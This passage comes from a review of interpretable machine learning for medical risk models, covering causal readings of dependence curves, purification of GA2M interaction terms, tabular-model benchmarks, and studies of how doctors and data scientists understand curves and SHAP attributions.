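Another option is to control the direction of a curve during training. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) does this for a credit model by building each curve from steps that can go in only one direction, so that, for example, predicted risk can never fall as a risk factor gets worse. This works well for removing noise from a curve that ought to rise. But it would be risky for asthma, because training still fits the model to the real death rates. If the asthma curve couldn't go down, the wheezing curve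 would tend to go down instead.

### When a curve shows a causal effect

Caruana points out that the asthma curve would be fine for an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Asthmatics die less often under that care. The curve correctly describes the model and the data, but a hospital deciding whom to send home can't use it, because its decision would change the care.

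Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when an average curve does show a causal effect. They noticed that Friedman's formula for the average curve is the same as a standard formula in causal inference, the back-door adjustment. Let Y be the outcome, X the swept input and C all the other inputs. The adjustment formula is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

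The left side is the expected outcome if someone set X to x for everyone, as an experimenter would. On the right, E[Y | X = x, C] is what a good risk model estimates, so averaging the model's predictions over people's actual values of C gives the average curve. The two sides are equal only under two conditions:

- The swept input doesn't affect any of the other inputs.
- The other inputs block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for everything that influences both the swept input and the outcome.

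An analyst can't check either condition from the model or its AUC, and so has to know something about how the data arose. One of Zhao and Hastie's examples is the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Pollution probably doesn't change the number of rooms in a house or its distance from the city centre, so the first condition is plausible. They fitted three types of model, and the average curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until these reach a fairly high level, then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal, because an unmeasured difference between the areas could also produce it.

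The asthma curve fails the first condition, since asthma affects wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which are all inputs. The bigger problem is that even if both conditions held, the curve would show the effect of having asthma in hospitals that rush asthmatics to intensive care, and that effect may have been a lower risk of death. The hospital needs to know the effect of sending an asthmatic home, which is a different intervention. Estimating that effect would require data on the care each patient received, including enough asthmatics who didn't get intensive care.

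### Causal dependence plots

When the swept input does affect other inputs, holding them fixed can reverse the direction of a curve. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an example with parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Apart from noise, the formulas are

F = 2P³

S = F − P²

If P goes from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, S falls by 0.75. But the same increase in income also raises funding from 0.25 to 2, and with both changes S rises by 1. An ordinary sweep of a perfect model would show only the fall.

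Their causal dependence plot lets the other inputs respond:

1. Write down a causal model of the inputs, stating which ones affect which. It doesn't need to include the outcome.
2. For each person and each grid value, set the swept input to that value and use the causal model to update every input it affects.
3. Run the risk model on the updated record.
4. Plot the resulting individual curves and their average.

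Loftus and colleagues prove that ordinary individual and average curves are a special case of the new plots, in which the analyst blocks all the updates. In causal terms, those curves show the input's direct effect on the prediction. The new plots can also show how predictions depend on something that isn't an input, such as a protected trait that affects the inputs. This would help an auditor looking for indirect discrimination.

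Causal dependence plots are only as accurate as the causal model, and they describe predictions instead of real outcomes. In the school example, the random forest that Loftus and colleagues fitted predicted higher salaries as income rose with funding fixed, although the true direct effect of income is negative. A causal dependence plot wouldn't have fixed the asthma problem either, because it would update wheezing and blood oxygen correctly but then pass them to a model that had still learned that asthmatics rarely die.

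Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, conclude that explanation methods describe a model and its data but don't explain why a disease occurs. They simulated a model for diagnosing kidney disease in hospital patients, so they knew the true causes. The model was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80, but its SHAP values would mislead anyone who read them causally:

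- **Smoking** mattered least, although it causes kidney disease in the simulation. It does so by raising blood pressure, and blood pressure was already an input.
- **Age** lowered the predicted risk, although it raises the true risk. Age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease.
- **Insulin** mattered most, although it has no effect on the disease. Diabetes causes both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no input for diabetes.

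Carriero and colleagues used SHAP with boosted trees, but they argue that the same holds for models that are transparent by design. They are right, because an additive model fitted to these data would learn the same associations. The age result also shows a risk of editing curves. An editor who knew that kidney disease becomes more common with age might reverse the curve, which would make the model worse at diagnosing hospital patients. A surprising curve is a reason to find out how the data arose and how the hospital will use the prediction, but it isn't enough to justify an edit.

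### Purifying the pairwise terms

The strongest objection to reading GA2M's curves is that they aren't unique. Adding a function of age to the age curve and subtracting it from the heat map for age and cancer leaves every prediction the same. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that two such versions of one model can appear to contradict each other.

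Suppose a model has flat curves for age and cancer, and this pairwise term in log-odds:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cancer | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that neither age nor cancer matters on its own. If all four groups are equally common, the mean is −0.20 for patients without cancer and 0.20 for those with it. Moving these means into the cancer curve leaves the rows with a mean of zero. Doing the same for the columns moves −0.15 and 0.15 into the age curve. What remains is

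| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cancer | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The predictions haven't changed. For example, a young patient without cancer still gets −0.20 − 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.60. But now both curves show an effect, and the heat map contains only what the curves can't represent.

Lengerich and colleagues call this purification. Their algorithm subtracts the weighted mean of each row and column from the pairwise term, adds it to the matching single-input curve, and repeats until all the means are zero. They prove that the algorithm converges quickly, and the result is unique as long as the weights are fixed and every combination of values has some weight.

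The weights are the share of people in each cell, and they affect the purified curve. If only 10% of patients at each age had cancer, the purified age curve would rise by 0.70 from young to old instead of 0.30, because it would mostly describe patients without cancer. When inputs are independent, as they are here, the purified curve has the same shape as the average curve in log-odds, so it also depends on whom the analyst averages over. Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the true distribution of the inputs, but admit that analysts seldom know it.

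In their tests, purification changed some models a lot. One model used boosted trees with two splits each, fitted to Californian house prices. Its heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this pattern. In the COMPAS data, the size and occasionally the sign of some effects changed with the choice of weights.

GA2M is less vulnerable because it fits the single curves before it adds any pairs. In a GA2M model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which was part of many pairs. The pneumonia model uses blood urea nitrogen in at least three of its ten pairs, so purification might change its published curve for that input too. Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals, because they show noise that was hidden in the heat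 maps.

Purification matters for editing as well. If part of asthma's effect is in a pairwise term, flattening the asthma curve leaves that part in the model. An editor should purify the model first and then check the pairwise terms.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*FlagGAM* (2026) lists several kinds of additive model. Some, such as neural additive models and GAMI-Net, use neural networks for the curves. Another is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), Microsoft's widely used successor to the pneumonia model. The model that Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited was an EBM.

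The 2015 results suggested that readable curves cost no accuracy compared with boosted trees and random forests, but those are no longer the strongest rivals. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model, including the EBM, on 51 carefully chosen data sets and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. A model's chance of beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

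chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. Boosted trees were still strong competitors in 2025, but neural networks had caught up with them when given enough computing time.

Boosted trees have since fallen behind tabular foundation models, which train in advance on huge numbers of data sets, often synthetic, and then make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, autumn 2026) includes leaderboards in which the best of these models leads the best boosted trees by 547 points on TabArena and by 236 points on the 98 classification data sets of a newer benchmark. An additive model that only keeps pace with boosted trees, as GA2M did in 2015, would no longer be near the top of these rankings.

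However, Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The heart attack survey shows how small the losses can be. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two inputs that mostly reflected an existing diagnosis, the AUCs were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |

The EBM performed 0.001 worse than CatBoost and TabICL here, but it scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes. Removing the two inputs had reduced every model's performance by about 0.05, roughly 11 times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models tested.

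This survey is an easy case for additive models. Even logistic regression comes within 0.004 of the best result, so flexible curves and interactions evidently add little. Where interactions matter more, the EBM could fall much further behind, and the only way to find out is to fit both kinds of model to the same data.

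## Twelve doctors reading eight risk curves

A hospital that uses an additive model relies on its doctors to notice patterns in the curves, like the one for asthma. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors can do this in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, by showing twelve doctors eight plots from a model of deaths in intensive care. The doctors mostly read the plots correctly but disagreed about which ones to keep. Other researchers have tested how well people understand attributions, but they have rarely compared attributions with curves on the same task.

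### The review task

The model used data from the first 48 hours of a stay in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues trained it on 14,681 stays at a Boston hospital. Its 34 inputs were the means and standard deviations of 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH. Like the pneumonia model, it added up one curve per input and a set of heat maps for pairs of inputs, in this case 34 of each. Its AUC was 0.850.

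The twelve doctors worked in anaesthesia and intensive care at University Hospital Münster in Germany. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents, who are still in training. A ten-minute video introduced the model and both kinds of plot.

Reviewing all 68 plots would have taken too long, so a machine learning researcher and two doctors picked four curves and four heat maps. Half of these fitted medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each plot, the participants had to:

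1. Read off the risk at a given value, such as a respiratory rate of 37.93 breaths per minute.
2. Find a value that gives a stated risk.
3. Judge three to five yes-or-no statements, such as whether 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30.
4. Decide whether to keep the plot in the model.
5. Rate how certain they were that they understood it, and note what helped or got in the way.

### How well the doctors read the plots

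The shares of correct answers were:

| | Reading off values | Yes-or-no statements |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific background | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Specialists | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Residents | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| All twelve | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Guessing would get half the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 0.83 means they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. The margin of ±0.02 that Hegselmann and colleagues give would be right if the 360 answers were unrelated, but they came from only 12 doctors and 30 statements, so another group of doctors could easily score several points higher or lower.

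The doctors did about as well on the heat maps as on the curves. This is surprising, because the people who picked the plots had found heat maps harder to interpret, and one of the doctors' two most common complaints was that heat maps showed only a weak signal without sharp borders. (The other was about curves that jump up and down.) The four curves came first in the questionnaire, so practice may have made up for the difficulty of the heat maps. Each plot also had its own statements, and some sets may have been easier than others. Values were hardest to read off curves whose input was a standard deviation, such as how much a patient's oxygen saturation had varied.

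The median rating for certainty was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Doctors with a scientific background were the most confident, although the specialists scored higher. Residents had the lowest scores and were also the least sure of themselves. (The paper gives their median as "slightly uncertain", which may be a misprint for "slightly certain".)

A doctor could answer every question without knowing how much a patient's risk changes. The curves showed risk as log-odds to base 10, and no question asked for a probability. For a patient at the model's baseline risk of 7.7%, a value of 0.150 on one of these curves means a risk of about 10.6%, which few people could work out in their heads. The questions also didn't cover a patient's total risk, which depends on all 68 plots. So the score of 0.83 measures how well doctors read single plots, which is easier than understanding the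 whole model.

### Which plots to keep

The doctors hardly agreed on what to keep in the model. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

So the doctors can't have consistently rejected the plots that contradicted medical knowledge, even though they read them as accurately as the others. If each doctor had rejected 80% of those plots and kept 80% of the others, alpha would have been about 0.37.

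Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most of the plots and would have treated the model's predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew. Both approaches are defensible because the right decision depends on how the hospital will use the predictions, as it did for the asthma curve. In the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether to include each plot for predicting deaths in hospital, but not how anyone would use the predictions.

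The doctors also didn't see error bars or the number of patients behind each part of a curve, which the researchers had left out to keep the task simple. Without them, nobody could tell a real surprise from noise. Even the people who picked the plots found it hard to say whether some of them contradicted medical knowledge.

Better information and a clearer purpose might well help doctors agree more. Until someone shows that they do, a hospital shouldn't let a single doctor approve a model, since a colleague might approve a quite different one.

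### What people understand from attributions

QCancer is a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other facts. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested two ways of explaining its predictions. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. One explanation was a SHAP chart. The other, Occlusion-1, is a sweep with a single grid value. It sets one input to a healthy baseline value, keeps the rest fixed, and reports how much the prediction changes.

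One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing, indigestion and a poor appetite. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. Without the trouble swallowing, it would be 1.1%, so Occlusion-1 assigns 30.8 percentage points to that symptom. It assigns 28.7 points to her age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking, 11.3 to appetite and −2.2 to body mass index. These add up to 108 points, over three times her total risk, because each factor raises the risk much more when the others are present. The numbers therefore can't be read as shares of her risk.

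To measure understanding, Rago and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table converts the odds in the paper to percentages and compares them with how well people thought they understood:

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct meaning, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Correct meaning, Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |
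| Self-rated understanding, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 chart (0–10) | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 text (0–10) | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Only the students who judged Occlusion-1 did reliably better than chance, but the difference between the two methods was not significant. People said they understood the text version of Occlusion-1 better than the SHAP chart. There was no text version of SHAP, so they may have preferred text to charts.

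Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test was hard, and the correct description of SHAP was vague. Participants did much better on the easier task of identifying the most important input, which they could do by finding the longest bar, without knowing what its length meant. On this task, 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four cases right.

The doctors' 83% and these low scores don't show that curves are easier to understand, because the questions were different. The doctors answered questions about what a plot showed, which is closer to finding the longest bar than to defining what it measures. On questions more like theirs, people do about as well with attributions. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 23 data scientists looked at SHAP plots for a model of survival on the Titanic, then answered ten multiple-choice questions.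 Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The novices studied the plots more thoroughly, while the experts skimmed them. The participants could also analyse the data in other ways, so the scores don't come from SHAP alone.

### Trust, satisfaction and advice-taking

Most studies of doctors and attributions don't measure understanding. In a 2025 trial, 63 surgeons and physicians saw a model's results in three forms: alone, with a SHAP chart, and with the chart plus a clinical interpretation. The main measure was the weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor sticks to their first estimate and 1 if they switch entirely to the model's. Among senior doctors, it rose from 0.34 to 0.57 with the chart and to 0.73 when the interpretation was added. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then to 0.73. Ratings for trust, satisfaction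 and ease of use rose too.

These large effects suggest that a few sentences of medical reasoning persuade doctors who have already seen a chart. They don't show that the doctors understood the model better. Giving the advice more weight improves a doctor's decisions only if the advice is good, and a well-written interpretation could also make bad advice more persuasive.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians alerts about patients who were getting worse, each with two lists of the main reasons that came from different explanation methods and didn't match. The clinicians weren't very concerned about this as long as the alert was right, because they would go and examine the patient anyway. That is a sensible way to use an alert, but every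 alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show whether the clinicians would have used the conflicting reasons to spot a false alarm.

Twelve of the fourteen linked their trust to whether the system matched their own thinking. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports the same thing from interviews with heart specialists and other health workers. Many liked SHAP charts partly because the top inputs were the ones they expected, and one of them admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also collected opinions from ten clinicians who compared SHAP with two alternatives.

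Doctors' opinions of explanations don't predict their behaviour very well. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors treating simulated cases of sepsis rated an AI system's explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the system's suggestions.

### Curves and attributions on the same data

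In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They gave eleven data scientists census data, a model that predicts high incomes, and one of two tools chosen at random. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used the SHAP software with a boosted-tree model that was about equally accurate.

The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age, so that predictions spiked at that age. Such a spike is easy to see on a curve, but only four of the eleven participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names.

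The choice of tool affected how well people did, but the comparison couldn't show whether curves or attributions work better. Both tools rank the inputs, show a plot for each input and break down individual predictions, so both groups had something like curves and something like attributions. The two groups were also looking at different models.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the research, few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less. This happened with both tools, so seeing curves evidently doesn't stop people from trusting a bad model.

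None of these studies gives one group a model's curves and another group the same model's attributions, then tests both groups. The claim that curves give a deeper understanding therefore rests on what the curves contain, not on measured comprehension. An individual curve includes the model's predictions at other values of an input and an attribution doesn't, so curves ought to be more helpful for questions about how the prediction would change if the input did. A fair trial would also have to include questions about why a prediction differs from the average, since that is what attributions explain.

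### Tools for changing the inputs

A user can also change an input and watch the prediction move, instead of studying a finished curve. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) presents a tool for doing this on a diagram of which inputs affect which, much like the causal model behind a causal dependence plot. The researchers compared a simplified version with SHAP among non-experts, to see whether it improved their understanding and helped them reach a desired outcome more efficiently. Each participant used both tools, and the SHAP version also had boxes for changing the inputs. This makes the comparison fairer to SHAP, but it also means the experiment tests the benefit of the diagram more than the benefit of varying an input.

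In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 30 participants answered questions about 12 patients at three points in an interactive analysis. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 63.6% and then to 65.8%. The gains were uneven. For one patient, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% and then fell to 33%, so a later step can undo part of an earlier gain. Part of the average gain may also come from participants thinking longer about each patient.

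GAM Changer, the tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), lets people edit the curves of an additive model as well as read them. Seven data scientists tried it on a loan default model after an eight-minute tutorial. The study assessed whether the tool was usable and useful, but not whether people understood the model or made good edits. All seven already built additive models at work and had answered an advert on the message board of a software library for such models, so they were much better prepared than most doctors would be.

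### Reading time and plausible stories

The Münster doctors reviewed eight of the 68 plots. At five minutes each, the whole set would take nearly six hours. Hegselmann and colleagues also trained a version with 714 inputs. Its AUC was 0.872, compared with 0.850 for the smaller model, but reviewing its single-input curves alone would take about 60 hours. The researchers kept the smaller model so that doctors could check it.

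Some plots also make little sense on their own. The model had a curve for a patient's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and separate curves for the parts of that score. A doctor has to read these curves together to know how consciousness affects the prediction.

Attributions are popular partly because they save this time. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, and all of them used rankings of inputs by average SHAP value, though they knew some of the drawbacks. The researchers then showed seven developers several rankings of the same inputs, each based on a different summary of the SHAP values. The developers became less certain that they understood the model and worried about how long the comparison would take. Some loss of confidence is probably an improvement, because people in the other study readily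 trusted nonsense.

Studying a curve for longer doesn't guarantee a better judgement, because experts can find a reason for almost any shape. The gambling experts explained a small drop in a curve, though the drop may not have been real. A doctor who sees predicted risk dip at a certain blood pH could probably explain that too. The model in Münster divided each input into as many as 256 intervals, so its curves could contain many meaningless dips.

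A hospital could guard against this by asking doctors to sketch the curve they expect before they see the real one. It could also mix in a few curves from models trained on shuffled outcomes, much as Goldstein and colleagues hide a real plot among simulated ones. If the doctors explain the fake curves as easily as the real ones, their explanations aren't a good reason to keep a curve in the model.
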